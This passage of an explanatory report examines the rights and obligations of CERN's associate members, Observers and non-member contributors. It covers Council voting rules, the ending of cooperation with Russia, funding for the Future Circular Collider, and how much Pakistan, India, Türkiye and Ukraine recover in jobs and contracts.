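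The 10% rate is an assumption, and India may have agreed to a higher one. At 15%, for example, the full contribution would be about 126 million and the increase about 107 million. The Council could reduce India's bill because of its low income per head, but India would also owe the special contribution towards past capital spending. Besides a vote, full membership would allow Indians to apply for permanent posts and remove the ceiling on jobs and contracts.

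### Should associates have a vote?

CERN withholds the vote from associate members mainly to give countries a reason to pay in full. Switzerland contributes 46.5 million francs in 2026. If it could keep its vote at the 10% rate, it would save almost 42 million a year, and the other members would have to make up the difference or accept a smaller programme. Several governments would presumably ask for the same terms.

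Full membership has attractions besides the vote. When Slovenia joined as the 25th Member State, CERN (2025) mentioned better access to jobs and contracts as well as voting rights. Those benefits would still give countries a reason to pay the full contribution if associates could vote. However, most members' firms win less than a proportionate share of supply contracts, so having no ceiling on contracts is worth little to many members. For these countries, the vote is probably a larger part of what the full contribution buys.

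Another risk is that many small contributors could outvote the few countries that pay most of the cost. This is already possible to some extent, since the 13 Member States that pay least form a simple majority of the 25 but supply only 12.5% of members' contributions. If all eleven associates had votes, a majority would be 19 of 36 states, and the 19 that pay least would supply just under 8% of the money.

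The CERN Council adopted a "double majority" procedure for some Finance Committee recommendations in 1991 and revised it in 1994, according to CERN's *Resolutions of Council, Committee of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA*. Under a double majority, a proposal needs the support of enough states, and those states must contribute enough of the budget. CERN's 1994 draft called for financial decisions to be "satisfactorily supported in terms of budgetary contributions".

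In 2002 the Council extended a weaker form of this test to most of the committee's other business. CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* cited expected membership growth as one reason. The extension was meant to last until CERN had finished building the LHC, but the committee's current mandate still contains a similar test.

For the budget, the Finance Committee now applies three conditions:

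1. Two thirds of the Member States voting must be in favour.
2. Those in favour must provide at least 70% of the contributions of the states present. An abstention counts as a vote against.
3. They must also provide at least 51% of the contributions of all Member States.

If all 25 members attend, Germany and any one of the United Kingdom, France or Italy can together block a budget recommendation, because each pair pays more than 30% of the total contributions. The 17 members that pay least could reach the two-thirds majority of states, but they provide less than 23% of the contributions.

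Associate members supply only about 3.5% of the money, so if they had votes in the committee under the same financial test, they could not push a budget through against the largest contributors. This weakens the objection that they would take control of the budget.

The test applies in the Finance Committee, but the Council appoints a Director-General or admits a member without counting contributions. At present, nine members can defeat a proposal that needs two thirds of all 25 by withholding their support. If the same rule applied to 36 voting states, 13 could defeat it, so the eleven associates would need only two members on their side. The associates have no obvious reason to vote as a bloc, but the large contributors would be taking a real risk in return for fairly little money.

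The case for giving associate members a vote is that they help pay for CERN, and some pay more than countries that do vote. India, for example, contributes more to CERN's budget than Romania, which has a vote on it. But if India pays the lowest associate rate, it gets a 90% discount on a contribution that members owe in full, so Romania contributes more relative to national income, the standard CERN itself uses.

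India could also apply for full membership. Türkiye did apply but withdrew its application, according to CERN's *Session Program* (2012), and later became an associate. An associate that prefers a low fee has less reason to complain about having no vote.

The case for denying associate members a vote on the budget seems stronger than the case for granting it. They have a better complaint about decisions on their own status, where they have neither a seat nor a vote.

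Giving associates a full vote would also be difficult, because it would almost certainly need an amendment to CERN's Convention, which all 25 members would have to accept. A smaller reform would be to let regular associates join the Finance Committee's indicative votes, as states in the pre-stage to membership already can. The Council could do that by revising the committee's mandate, which requires the votes of two thirds of all Member States.

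### What the review of 2018–2019 changed

Associates still have no vote, although the Council looked at governance when it reviewed enlargement. It set up a working group in June 2018 (CERN, *President's Report on Decisions Taken Since the Last Open Session*, 2018). That November, the group was due to discuss the balance between rights and obligations if it had time (CERN, *Council WG Review Geographical Enlargement Policy*, 2018).

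CERN's *Council WG Review Geographical Enlargement Policy* (2019) lists an overview of the rights and obligations of members, associates and non-members on the working group's agenda for January 2019. "Governance with a significantly enlarged Membership" came last, again to be discussed only if time allowed. It was a regular item in February and again in April, when the group also had a draft of its report to discuss.

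That title suggests the group was at least as concerned about having too many voters as about associates having no vote. The Council approved the group's report in closed session in September, according to CERN's *Hundred and Ninety-Fourth Session of the Council* (2019).

Two months later, Tsesmelis (2019) publicly summarized the review in *News from CERN International Relations*. The review's aims included effective governance, financial needs and efficient operation. The conclusions he presented concerned closer ties with non-members and the future of Observer status, but did not include a vote for associate members. The Standard Terms that the Council revised that December did not give them one either.

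At the same December session, the Council created a second working group, on CERN's governance as a whole. Its first priority was decision-making and voting in the Council. By June 2021 it was comparing CERN with similar international organisations (CERN (2021)), and that September the Council approved its recommendations on the subject. The Finance Committee's 2022 mandate and the Council's 2023 rules came afterwards. Both reserve formal votes for Member States, so the Council did not take either of these recent opportunities to give associates a formal vote.

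### Influence without a vote

Associate members may still influence decisions by speaking, but outsiders can find little evidence of how often this works. CERN normally limits access to the minutes of restricted meetings, and its public summaries give the conclusions but rarely say which country argued for what.

The Council's preference for unanimity should help a persuasive associate member. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as possible, even where a simple majority would be enough. In December 2019, for example, it was unanimous on the 2020 cost index, changes to the staff rules and the appointment of the Director-General. If an associate's objection convinces even one or two members, the others have some reason to look for a compromise.

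The Finance Committee is probably the best place for an associate member to raise an objection, because waiting for the Council meeting may be too late. In 2002 the Council noted that it had in practice never contradicted the committee's recommendations. Under the present rules, a proposal that needs the committee's support and doesn't get it goes back for further work. The Council may vote without that support only after a second attempt to get it.

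Cyprus offers the clearest evidence that an associate can get what it asks for. In December 2020 the Council agreed to Cyprus's request to postpone a review visit by a year, and in 2024 it took only three weeks to approve the country's request for regular associate membership. The Council also passed resolutions on Ukraine's contribution for each year from 2022 to 2025, though members' reaction to Russia's invasion explains those at least as well as anything Ukraine said in meetings. Both cases concern a country's own status or payments, so they are not evidence that associates can change CERN's budget or its choice of accelerator.

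Some scientists from non-member countries also have a say through the Scientific Policy Committee. The committee elects its members for their eminence, without regard to nationality, and the Council appoints them. A leading Indian or Brazilian physicist could therefore help write the committee's advice, while either country's official representative could attend only as an observer. But members serve as scientists, so a government cannot count on them to argue for its interests.

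Delegates from associate members have a harder time gaining office in the Council itself, because its two vice-presidents must be Member State delegates and its President normally is one when elected. The Council admitted Israel as a full member in December 2013, and less than eight years later it elected the Israeli physicist Eliezer Rabinovici as its President. An equally respected physicist from India would not normally have that opportunity while India remained an associate.

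## What rights do countries have that contribute without being members or associates?

At the end of 2023, 35% of CERN's users worked at institutes in countries that were neither members nor associates. The United States had 2,007 of the 12,370 users, more than any Member State (Tsesmelis, 2024, *CERN International Relations Update*). These countries have no vote in the CERN Council, and most have no seat. They take part through three kinds of arrangement, and a country can have all three at once.

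| Arrangement | Who agrees to it | What the contributor gives | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer status | The Council, by two thirds of all Member States | For a state, a "substantial" contribution to a major project | A seat at some Council meetings, with the right to speak |
| International Cooperation Agreement | CERN and a government, ministry or national agency | Whatever the attached protocols specify | A legal basis for its institutes to work with CERN |
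| Memorandum of Understanding | CERN, the participating institutes and their funding agencies | Money, equipment or labour for one experiment or project | A place in that experiment or project |

A cooperation agreement by itself commits a country to little, because the details are in protocols and addenda that each cover a particular project or programme. The signatory is often a research body or a ministry. In December 2025, for example, the Council approved agreements with Indonesia's National Research and Innovation Agency and Oman's Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Innovation (CERN Council, *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council*, 2025). Such agreements normally run for five years and then renew automatically for another five, unless one side gives written notice at least six months before the end (CERN, 2023).

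Memoranda of Understanding set out what each participant will contribute to building, running and upgrading an experiment. CERN also uses them for the computing network that processes LHC data and for studies of future accelerators.

China has no institutional status at CERN, yet its institutes had 414 users there at the end of 2023, more than any associate and more than all but five Member States. In November 2026 CERN renewed a memorandum with a consortium of 25 Chinese universities and institutes, which work on the four main LHC experiments, on accelerators and on computing (China News Service, 2026).

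### What the United States and Japan gave to the LHC

The United States agreed in December 1997 to provide goods and services worth $531 million. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, set out how the government would divide the money:

- $110 million for three national laboratories, Brookhaven, Fermilab and Lawrence Berkeley, to design and build equipment for the parts of the accelerator where the beams meet
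- $90 million for purchases from American firms
- $331 million for components of the ATLAS and CMS detectors

The U.S. Department of Energy paid $450 million of the total, and the National Science Foundation paid $81 million. The work finished on budget and ahead of its September 2008 deadline, according to AIP's *U.S. Contribution to LHC* (2008).

The United States could spend most of the money at home because it contributed in kind. Its laboratories designed the magnets, and $90 million of orders were set aside for its firms. An associate pays cash into CERN's budget, and its firms must compete for contracts, up to a ceiling. In this respect, the non-member's arrangement is better for a country with strong laboratories and a large industry.

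Physics World's *Japan increases contribution to LHC* (1998) put the American contribution at 776 million Swiss francs. The true American share of the project was smaller than this figure implies, even though it equals more than a fifth of what CERN then expected the accelerator (2.6 billion francs) and the two largest detectors (475 million each) to cost. American project budgets usually include staff costs, which CERN's estimates at the time largely left out, and CERN Courier later put the contribution of all countries outside Europe to the accelerator at only about 10%.

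Congress nearly stopped the deal. Many legislators resented what they saw as Europe's failure to support the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger American machine that Congress had cancelled in 1993. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Science Committee, objected to the first draft in early 1997. He pointed out that the host of an accelerator traditionally paid the full cost of building it, and that the United States would have "no formal management role" (AIP).

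*Revised LHC deal quiets congress* reported that the negotiators revised the draft to guarantee American scientists a role in research on the LHC. The agreement also capped the American contribution and left CERN to pay for any overruns (AIP). The United States became an Observer at the Council session where the two sides signed the agreement (CERN). Observer status gave it a seat at the Council but did not resolve Sensenbrenner's complaint about management.

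Japan had contributed earlier. Its first 5 billion yen, in May 1995, went into a special fund for specific LHC components (CERN Courier). The science minister, Kaoru Yosano, said he hoped Japan would speed up international cooperation by paying before other non-members (CERN). Japan added 3.85 billion yen in December 1996 and promised another 5 billion in May 1998 (CERN (1998)). The total of 13.85 billion yen was worth about 160 million francs.

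Other non-members gave less. In 1996, Russia agreed to make contributions worth 67 million francs to the accelerator and the same amount to the detectors, and Canada promised equipment worth 30 million Canadian dollars (CERN).

The number of scientists a country has at CERN is only loosely related to how much it contributes. Japan had 219 users there at the end of 2023, about a ninth of the American number, although its contribution to the LHC was about a fifth of the American one.

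### What an Observer may attend

The Council planned in 2010 to phase out Observer status for states, but in September 2019 it decided to keep it on new terms. To qualify, a state must now make a substantial contribution to a major project, and the Council decides for each project how large a contribution is required. An Observer state may attend open Council meetings and the agenda items of restricted meetings that concern its project. It may speak but not vote. Its status ends when the project does, unless it has contributed enough to another one.

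For the High-Luminosity LHC (HL-LHC), an upgrade that will produce many more collisions, the threshold for Observer status is 25 million francs. Japan's agreed contributions in kind came to 23 million. In August 2024 KEK, the Japanese accelerator laboratory, offered another 2 million in cash, and a month later the Council granted Japan Observer status for the upgrade, according to the CERN Council's *Council Resolution Concerning the Granting of Observer Status to Japan* (2024). The United States already had that status, and both countries had been Observers for the original LHC since the 1990s.

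Japan in effect paid the last 2 million francs for a seat. That was cheap, since the HL-LHC should run from 2030 to 2041 and the whole threshold is less than India pays CERN in a year and a half. But the seat gives a right to attend only some of the Council's discussions. According to CERN Council's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), the restricted session in June 2026 covered the LHC and its upgrade under one heading, and the medium-term plan, the draft 2027 budget and the preparations for a new collider as separate items. On a strict reading of the rules, Japan and the United States had a right to attend only for the LHC item, whereas an associate could stay for all of them.

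The European Union and UNESCO are Observers too, but as international organisations they may attend only the public, open meetings.

For the United States, associate membership would cost far more. Its economy is about six times the size of Germany's, and Germany pays CERN 252 million francs a year. At the minimum associate rate of 10%, the United States would owe roughly 150 million francs a year, unless the Council capped the sum. Its entire contribution to the LHC, at the 1998 exchange rate, would cover about five years of that. In return, it would get access to jobs and contracts that it does not much need, because it has large laboratories of its own.

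### How rights work inside an experiment

For most physicists, rights in the experiment matter more than a government's seat on the Council. ATLAS and CMS are collaborations of institutes, and each institute belongs because it has signed the memorandum and does part of the work.

The institutes send representatives to a collaboration board, which makes the main decisions about the experiment and elects the spokesperson who leads it. In ATLAS each institute has one vote, so a university in a non-member country has the same voting power as one in Germany. The funding agencies meet CERN's managers separately in a resources review board, which monitors spending and approves the budget for shared running costs. An agency sits on that board because it pays for part of the experiment, whatever its country's status at CERN.

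Authorship and access to data follow the same principle. Scientists qualify to sign the collaboration's papers by working on the experiment through one of its institutes. Funding agencies share the experiment's common running costs according to how many of their authors hold doctorates. A country with more of these authors therefore pays more towards the experiment, but its payments to CERN's own budget do not depend on that number.

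Scientists from non-member countries can lead CERN's experimental collaborations. Stéphane Willocq of the University of Massachusetts Amherst was spokesperson-elect of ATLAS at the end of 2024, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

A physicist in Toronto or Seoul can design part of a detector, analyse its data and help run the experiment without Canada or South Korea joining CERN. Associate status would mainly add eligibility for CERN's own jobs and contracts, and a seat in the Council.

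A Council seat also has some value to scientists, because the Council decides how long the accelerator runs and what will replace it. An experiment's collaboration board can decide how to analyse collisions, but its authority doesn't extend beyond the detector.

This division also lets non-members use the accelerators without paying a regular share of their upkeep. If they paid the Member States' average of about 165,000 francs per user, the United States would owe roughly 330 million francs a year and Japan 36 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both because it ignores the equipment they have supplied, but it helps explain the policy the Council adopted in 2019. CERN's managers are to explore closer institutional ties with non-members that have many users. Where neither membership nor associate membership is appropriate, they are to encourage those states to pay "a fair share"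 of infrastructure, maintenance and operation through their cooperation agreements, as Tsesmelis explained that year.

Encouragement is a fairly weak way to get a country to pay more. CERN could refuse to renew its agreement with a country that declined, but the experiments would then lose that country's money, equipment and specialists.

### How CERN ended its cooperation with Russia

Russia was an Observer, had a cooperation agreement and took part in several experiments. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, including several hundred from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, according to Physics Today.

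On 8 March 2022, twelve days after the invasion, the Council suspended Russia's Observer status and ruled out new collaborations. On 25 March it stopped CERN from taking on new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes, cancelled or suspended joint events, and withdrew CERN's scientists from those countries' scientific committees. It also endorsed management's decision to suspend all exchanges of money, materials and staff (CERN Council's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022)).

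CERN had suspended an Observer before: Yugoslavia, following decisions by the United Nations and the European Union. That suspension was already in force when Japan became an Observer in 1995 (CERN).

The Russian government lost its seat at Council meetings when it lost Observer status, but removing Russian scientists from the experiments required the Council to end the underlying cooperation agreements. The Council chose to let them expire, announcing its intention in June 2022 and confirming it on 15 December 2023. Belarus's agreement expired on 27 June 2024 and Russia's on 30 November 2024. The Council does not publish its votes, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), which republished an investigation by the science outlet T-invariant, reports that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained in December 2023.

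The December resolution ended the agreement, the protocols and the experiments' memoranda (World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*). The main weakness of rights that a country holds through an experiment is that the Council, where non-members have no vote, can take them away, even if the country's institutes have contributed years of work.

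The long notice period gave people time to leave or find other employers. At the end of 2022, 873 CERN users still had a home institute in Russia, and a year later 779 did (CERN). In September 2024 CERN's spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, said just under 500 people would have to stop (Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024)). By the last days of November the number had fallen below 350, and most of them did not live in Geneva (Bluewin's *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024)).

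The measures applied to scientists' institutes, not their nationality, so a Russian physicist employed in Hamburg or Chicago could continue working at CERN. About 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States that let them stay. CERN gave priority to people who could not safely return, some of whom had signed statements against the Russian government, and to those who would be hard to replace on the accelerator and experiments.

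In spring 2023 the experiments made their own decision to stop printing the names of Russian institutes in their author lists, though the scientists remained authors. Those who left in November 2024 were to stay on the lists for another year, as is usual for anyone who leaves a collaboration. About 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year so they could finish their theses.

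CERN and its partners also had to replace Russia's money. Russia had been paying about 2.3 million francs a year towards running the LHC experiments, 4.5% of the total. Marsollier put Russia's pledge to the upgrade at 40 million francs, while Joachim Mnich, then CERN's director for research and computing, told Physics Today that it was 50 million, in kind over several years. CERN promised to fill the gap and expected no delay. Both figures are well above the 25 million that later secured Japan's new seat.

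Russia's contribution to the running costs was easy to replace, but its skills were harder to replace because Russian groups had designed, built and operated parts of the detectors. Mnich thought colleagues had taken over the necessary knowledge in most cases, but he accepted that science might suffer in a few.

### Why the Dubna institute was treated differently

CERN did not end its agreement with JINR, although the institute is in Russia and the Russian government provides most of its money. Marsollier said this was because JINR is an international organisation. It has 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, and its own agreement with CERN, separate from Russia's.

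CERN's ties with JINR remained in dispute despite that legal difference. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, told Physics Today that JINR worked with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for acquiring, or trying to acquire, items for the military. According to public records, Russia supplied nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees. Ukraine's representative to the Council, Borys Grynyov, warned in The Times that the institute gave Moscow a "backdoor" to the latest scientific advances. As an associate member, Ukraine could lobby full members but could not vote. Hannes Jung, a German physicist on CMS, wanted to keep the ties because they would make later cooperation easier.

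The renewal rules then helped JINR. Its agreement was due to renew automatically in January 2025 unless one side gave six months' notice, so the Council's June 2024 session was the last ordinary one at which members could stop it. According to T-invariant's sources, 13 of 23 Member States voted to end the agreement, a majority but short of the required two thirds. An attempt in March had failed in the same way, reportedly because Germany abstained. If these accounts are right, ten states were enough to keep the agreement in force, because renewal required no vote. Under its terms, the agreement should now last until January 2030.

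In practice, JINR's rights are much reduced. Its Observer status is still suspended, and the other restrictions from March 2022 still apply (CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*). Existing work may continue, but CERN starts no new joint projects with JINR and accepts only scientists who were already involved.

Some physicists from other Russian laboratories hoped to keep working at CERN by taking a second affiliation with the institute in Dubna. CERN's ban on newcomers ruled that out for most of them. The Kurchatov Institute employed many of the Russians at CERN, and its head, Mikhail Kovalchuk, forbade his staff to try.

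### Who will help pay for the next collider?

CERN's proposed successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider (FCC), which would need a new circular tunnel about 90 kilometres long. WinFuture (*Nachfolger des LHC*, 2026) puts the cost at about 16 billion euros and expects difficult negotiations over funding.

CERN's leaders doubt that the LHC's arrangements would be enough because of the sum that would be left to fund. If countries outside Europe again supplied about a tenth of the 16 billion euros, they would contribute 1.6 billion. The remaining 14.4 billion is more than the Member States pay CERN for everything in ten years.

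CERN could accept a cap on the American contribution to the LHC, and responsibility for overruns, partly because the machine went into an existing tunnel, which removed the construction risk most likely to raise the price. The FCC has no such tunnel, so the same terms would also leave the members with a much larger risk.

In May 2025 the CERN Council had no consensus for going ahead with the Future Circular Collider, mainly because of doubts about whether CERN could afford it. The Council's *The Future Circular Collider*, a presentation to the project's annual meeting, described the managers' ability to attract large outside contributions as critical after the 2026 strategy decision. It also closely linked these contributions to governance. Contributors might be states or private bodies, and the Council would help define the terms of any negotiation. But the members all wanted CERN to keep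 its European character, which limits how much control they are likely to share.

On 22 May 2026 the Council made a larger accelerator part of its strategy and asked CERN's managers to seek political support and funding, so that it could decide by 2028 whether to build it (Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026)). In June it approved the accelerator's next design phase. The project still lacks funding. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, considered the scientific case settled but not the funding. Florencia Canelli, one of the Council's two vice-presidents, thought construction far from guaranteed in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (2026).

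Private donors have so far been more forthcoming in public than non-member governments. Donors including the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel, and a fund of Eric and Wendy Schmidt have pledged 860 million euros for the Future Circular Collider (AlphaGalileo's *Private donors pledge 860 million euros for CERN’s Future Circular Collider*), about 5% of its cost. Private donors cannot become members or associates, since only states are eligible.

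CERN has not yet decided what say contributors to the FCC would have. Under the 2019 rules, the Council could set a contribution threshold for the project and make any state that reached it an Observer. That state could then speak on FCC matters for as long as the collider ran. This may satisfy a country giving 25 million francs, but it would be a poor offer to one giving a billion, especially if its parliament raised the objection that Sensenbrenner did in 1997.

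A board of the main contributors to the accelerator would give non-members more say over it without giving them a vote on the rest of CERN's work. Funding agencies supervise experiments through similar boards. The members would still have to decide whether the accelerator's board could overrule them on cost or schedule.

CERN's finance director presented possible governance models to the Council in December 2025, and the delegates will meet in Tallinn in February 2027 to prepare their position. The December session was closed, so the countries that CERN hopes will contribute had no right to attend the discussion of what it might offer them.

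## How has associate membership worked for the countries that hold it?

No country has given up associate status except to become a full member. Most of the smaller associates now reach the ceiling on jobs and contracts, mainly because CERN employs their nationals. India pays the most and appears to recover less than half of its contribution.

### Jobs, users and contracts by country

The table covers the eight current associates that joined before 2024. CERN (2020) counted staff, fellows and trainees by nationality, while CERN (2025) counted users by the location of their home institute. The return coefficients come from *Report on Procurement during the period 1 January to 31 December 2022* (Unnervik, 2023).

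| Associate | Status since | Staff, end of 2019 | Fellows and trainees, end of 2019 | Users, end of 2024 | Return on supplies, 2019–2022 | Known years at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 2015 | 1 | 8 | 151 | 1.17 | None |
| Pakistan | 2015 | 2 | 8 | 35 | 0.56 | 2024, 2026 |
| Cyprus | 2016 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 0.44 | 2026 |
| Ukraine | 2016 | 1 | 9 | 27 | 0.29 | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
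| India | 2017 | 3 | 22 | 158 | 0.39 | None |
| Lithuania | 2018 | 2 | 4 | 21 | 1.09 | 2025, 2026 |
| Croatia | 2019 | 0 | 4 | 35 | 0.58 | 2025 |
| Latvia | 2021 | Not yet an associate | Not yet an associate | 22 | 0.68 | 2026 |

At the end of 2019, the seven countries that were already associate members supplied 11 of CERN's 2,660 staff members, while France supplied 977. The seven had a larger share of fellowships, the forerunner of today's graduate posts, with 33 of 770. These counts come from the early years of associate membership, when Croatia had only just joined, and CERN has since published newer editions of these statistics, up to 2025.

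A return coefficient of 1.0 does not mean that a country gets its money back, because the coefficient compares its share of supply contracts with its share of the budget. CERN bought supplies worth 254 million francs in 2022, about a fifth of what members and associates now contribute in a year. A rough rule is therefore:

supply contracts ≈ 0.2 × return coefficient × contribution

Latvia's figures for 2024 fit this rule. Its coefficient was between 0.3 and 0.4 and its contribution was 1.066 million francs, so the rule predicts contracts worth between 64,000 and 85,000 francs. *3rd Joint CERN-Latvia Liaison Update on Procurement Matters* (Hartley, 2024) gives the actual figure as 75,000 francs.

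By the same rule, Pakistan's coefficient of 0.56 corresponds to contracts worth about 11% of its contribution, and Ukraine's 0.29 to about 6%. Yet both countries had reached their ceilings by 19 March 2024, according to *Report on Procurement for 2023* (Lara, 2024). Unless their firms had just won unusually large orders, most of the money must have gone to pay their nationals.

### How jobs crowd out contracts

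Latvia, for example, contributed 1.066 million francs in 2024. CERN's breakdown shows that it spent 964,000 of this on personnel and 75,000 on purchases, which left about 26,000 for further orders. Hartley told the Finance Committee that Latvia was "severely constrained" in bidding. Latvian firms had found work at CERN, including welding moulds, spacers and software, but they could win almost nothing more.

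Estonia had a similar problem while it was an associate, from February 2021 until it became a full member in August 2024. In *ILO perspective* (2025), a joint presentation with Latvia's officer, Estonia's industrial liaison officer called the limit on returns a "perpetual risk" for a country with a tiny fee. Large contracts were out of reach from the start, and in the second half of each year even orders of 100,000 to 200,000 francs became difficult. Meanwhile, CERN spent more on Estonian personnel every year.

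Estonian firms still did well with the opportunities that remained. They earned 82,000 francs in 2021, 378,000 in 2022, 564,000 in 2023 and 440,000 in 2024. But the totals were hard to track during the year. In late November 2024, a provisional count put that year's total at 963,000 francs, more than twice the final figure. Such uncertainty makes it hard for a liaison officer to tell firms whether a bid is worth the effort.

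Latvia's liaison officer has responded to the limit by concentrating on research and development projects. That seems sensible, since most of the extra firms encouraged to bid would not win contracts.

CERN's purchasing staff also see the ceiling as a problem. Unnervik listed it among the difficulties of 2022. In March 2024 Lara, the head of procurement, told the liaison officers that CERN would place no new contracts in Pakistan or Ukraine that year. CERN's published rules do not make entirely clear what happens at the ceiling, but in this case CERN intended to stop orders completely.

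Associate status has therefore helped small countries mainly by getting their people jobs and training at CERN. That may be enough for a science ministry, but a government should not promise its manufacturers that they will benefit much from associate status.

### Pakistan

Pakistan had been working with CERN for two decades before it became an associate on 31 July 2015. The two sides signed a cooperation agreement in 1994. Three years later the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission agreed to provide eight magnet supports, worth $0.5 million, for the CMS detector. In a 2000 agreement, Pakistan took on part of the system that detects muons, heavier relatives of the electron, which raised its contribution to $1.8 million, according to CERN Courier. Its teams built and installed 320 detector chambers for CMS and made the feet that carry the central part of the magnet's iron yoke (CERN). They also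 made parts for ATLAS and the LHC.

Pakistan applied for associate status in February 2013. The CERN Council responded favourably that October and sent a team of experts, who supported the application. *Pakistan Becomes the First Associate CERN Member from Asia*, published by the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presented the outcome as a national first.

Pakistan now owes an associate membership fee of about 2 million francs a year. At face value, that is more than everything it promised CMS in the agreements of 1997 and 2000. The money under those agreements was also spent in Pakistan, because Pakistani workshops made the parts.

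At the end of 2019, CERN had two Pakistani staff members and eight Pakistani fellows or trainees. It also paid, in full or in part, 35 visiting or associated personnel from Pakistan, compared with 22 from India and five from Türkiye. Subsistence payments to visiting and associated personnel count towards the ceiling, which probably explains how Pakistan reached it with so few contracts.

Some Pakistanis doubted from the start that the country's industry could compete for CERN contracts. A letter in The Express Tribune conceded that winning them would take a lot of effort and technical skill, but argued that Pakistani engineers had already shown they could do such work, for example on the support structure for the CMS magnet. The letter was right about their ability, but Pakistan supplied those parts as contributions to an experiment, without having to win a tender on price. The results since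 then have been modest.

Pakistan's associate membership appears secure. A team of five CERN experts visited to consider extending it for another five years (Daily Times' *CERN reviews associate membership of Pakistan*), and another CERN delegation visited about a decade after Pakistan joined. Published after that later visit, the Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN)'s delegation visits Pakistan* lists scientific knowledge, technology and the training of young scientists among the benefits.

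The Pakistani think tank CISS calls for full membership in *Why CERN should make Pakistan a full member now*. That would remove the ceiling that shut out Pakistani firms in 2024. But if Pakistan now pays the minimum rate of 10%, full membership would cost it about 20 million francs a year. Pakistan had 35 users at the end of 2024, so it would pay more than half a million francs a year for each of them.

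### India

Indian physicists, mainly from the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, have taken part in CERN experiments since the 1960s. They supplied part of the L3 detector, and an accelerator laboratory in Indore delivered hardware for the LHC's predecessor. India later contributed to the LHC and its CMS and ALICE experiments, and it runs two of the centres that process LHC data. India became an associate member on 16 January 2017, according to CERN's *India*.

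The Indian government approved the plan for associate membership in 2015. A CERN delegation discussed it with two ministers in February 2016, and both hoped it would deepen an already long cooperation (domain-b's *CERN delegation discusses issues related to India's associate membership* (2016)). When the CERN Council approved the application that September, the science minister, Harsh Vardhan, announced "Great Opportunities for Indian Industry to bid for contracts in advanced technologies", according to Business Standard's *India to become Associate Member of CERN*. Contracts are a fair test of the result because the minister put them first.

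Indian firms started very slowly. Their four-year return coefficient was only 0.17 before rising to 0.39 for 2019–2022 and 0.53 for 2020–2023. For 2022 alone, the coefficient was 0.91, a result Unnervik highlighted.

The sums are still small compared with the fee. By the rough rule above, a coefficient of 0.53 means India gets back about 11% of its contribution in supply contracts, or 2 million of the 18 million francs it owed for 2025. Even at the 2022 level, it would get back little more than 3 million.

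Jobs at CERN fall well short of making up the difference between India's contribution and the value of its contracts. At the end of 2019, CERN had 47 Indian staff, fellows, trainees and other paid or partly paid associates. If each cost CERN 150,000 francs, which is surely too much for the students, the total was about 7 million. Adding 2 million in contracts brings this to half of India's contribution. The estimate combines figures from different years, and CERN may have hired more Indians since, but India is not among the countries that reached the ceiling in 2025 or 2026.

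India shows some signs of progress. Its firms took part in a group of five software development contracts that, according to CERN, performed well in 2025. But by March 2026 India was no longer among the 12 countries eligible for limited tendering, so its firms had lost that help while the country was still poorly balanced.

India's return is weak partly because the country is large. Its fee is based on its national income, but its 158 users are only a few more than Türkiye's 151. India would need about 18 million francs a year in jobs and contracts to reach its ceiling, while Latvia needs only about a million. Archana Sharma, an Indian-born scientist at CERN, told the news agency PTI (via ThePrint) that India could play an even bigger part in the upgrade of the LHC. Supplying more equipment for the upgrade would probably give Indian laboratories valuable work, but India could also have supplied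 it as an Observer, the status it held from 2002.

### Türkiye

Türkiye has had more success with contracts than any other regular associate, but it has placed very few people on CERN's staff. It applied for full membership, withdrew the application and became an associate in May 2015. CERN had no Turkish nationals on its staff at the end of 2018, and one joined in 2019. There were also three Turkish fellows and five trainees.

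Turkish firms had a return coefficient of 1.17 for 2019–2022, slightly above Lithuania's 1.09. CERN's March 2026 list classes five associates as well balanced for supplies. Four of them, Croatia, Lithuania, Pakistan and Ukraine, qualify automatically because they reached their ceilings in 2025 or 2026. The fifth, Türkiye, qualified without this rule.

With a coefficient of 1.17, Türkiye's supply contracts are probably worth about 1.2 million francs a year, roughly a quarter of what it pays. Türkiye could gain many more jobs before reaching the ceiling. It also has a reasonable pool of candidates. At the end of 2019, 164 Turkish nationals were CERN users, half of them on CMS, and the number of users at Turkish institutes grew from 129 to 151 during 2024.

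Türkiye could get more from its fee by helping young scientists and engineers apply to CERN. Latvia would gain little from such a policy because it has already used most of its ceiling on personnel.

### Ukraine

Ukraine became an associate in 2016. The Council appointed a team to review its status in September 2021, five months before Russia's full-scale invasion.

The war has probably affected what Ukraine pays. The Council passed a resolution on Ukraine's contribution for each year from 2022 to 2025, which it would probably not have needed to do if Ukraine had been paying as usual. The resolutions presumably changed the amount or the timing. CERN's lists of contributions show only what is due, not what has been paid.

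Participation from Ukrainian institutes held steady during the third year of the war, with 27 users at the end of both 2023 and 2024. CERN had 97 users of Ukrainian nationality at the end of 2019, but that number includes people working for institutes abroad, so comparing it with the 27 does not show how many users were lost in the war.

Ukrainian firms have won little business from CERN. Their return coefficient for 2020–2023 was 0.27, the lowest of any country for which CERN could calculate one. Lara took account of the situation in Ukraine and Israel when she judged CERN's progress in helping the countries with the worst returns.

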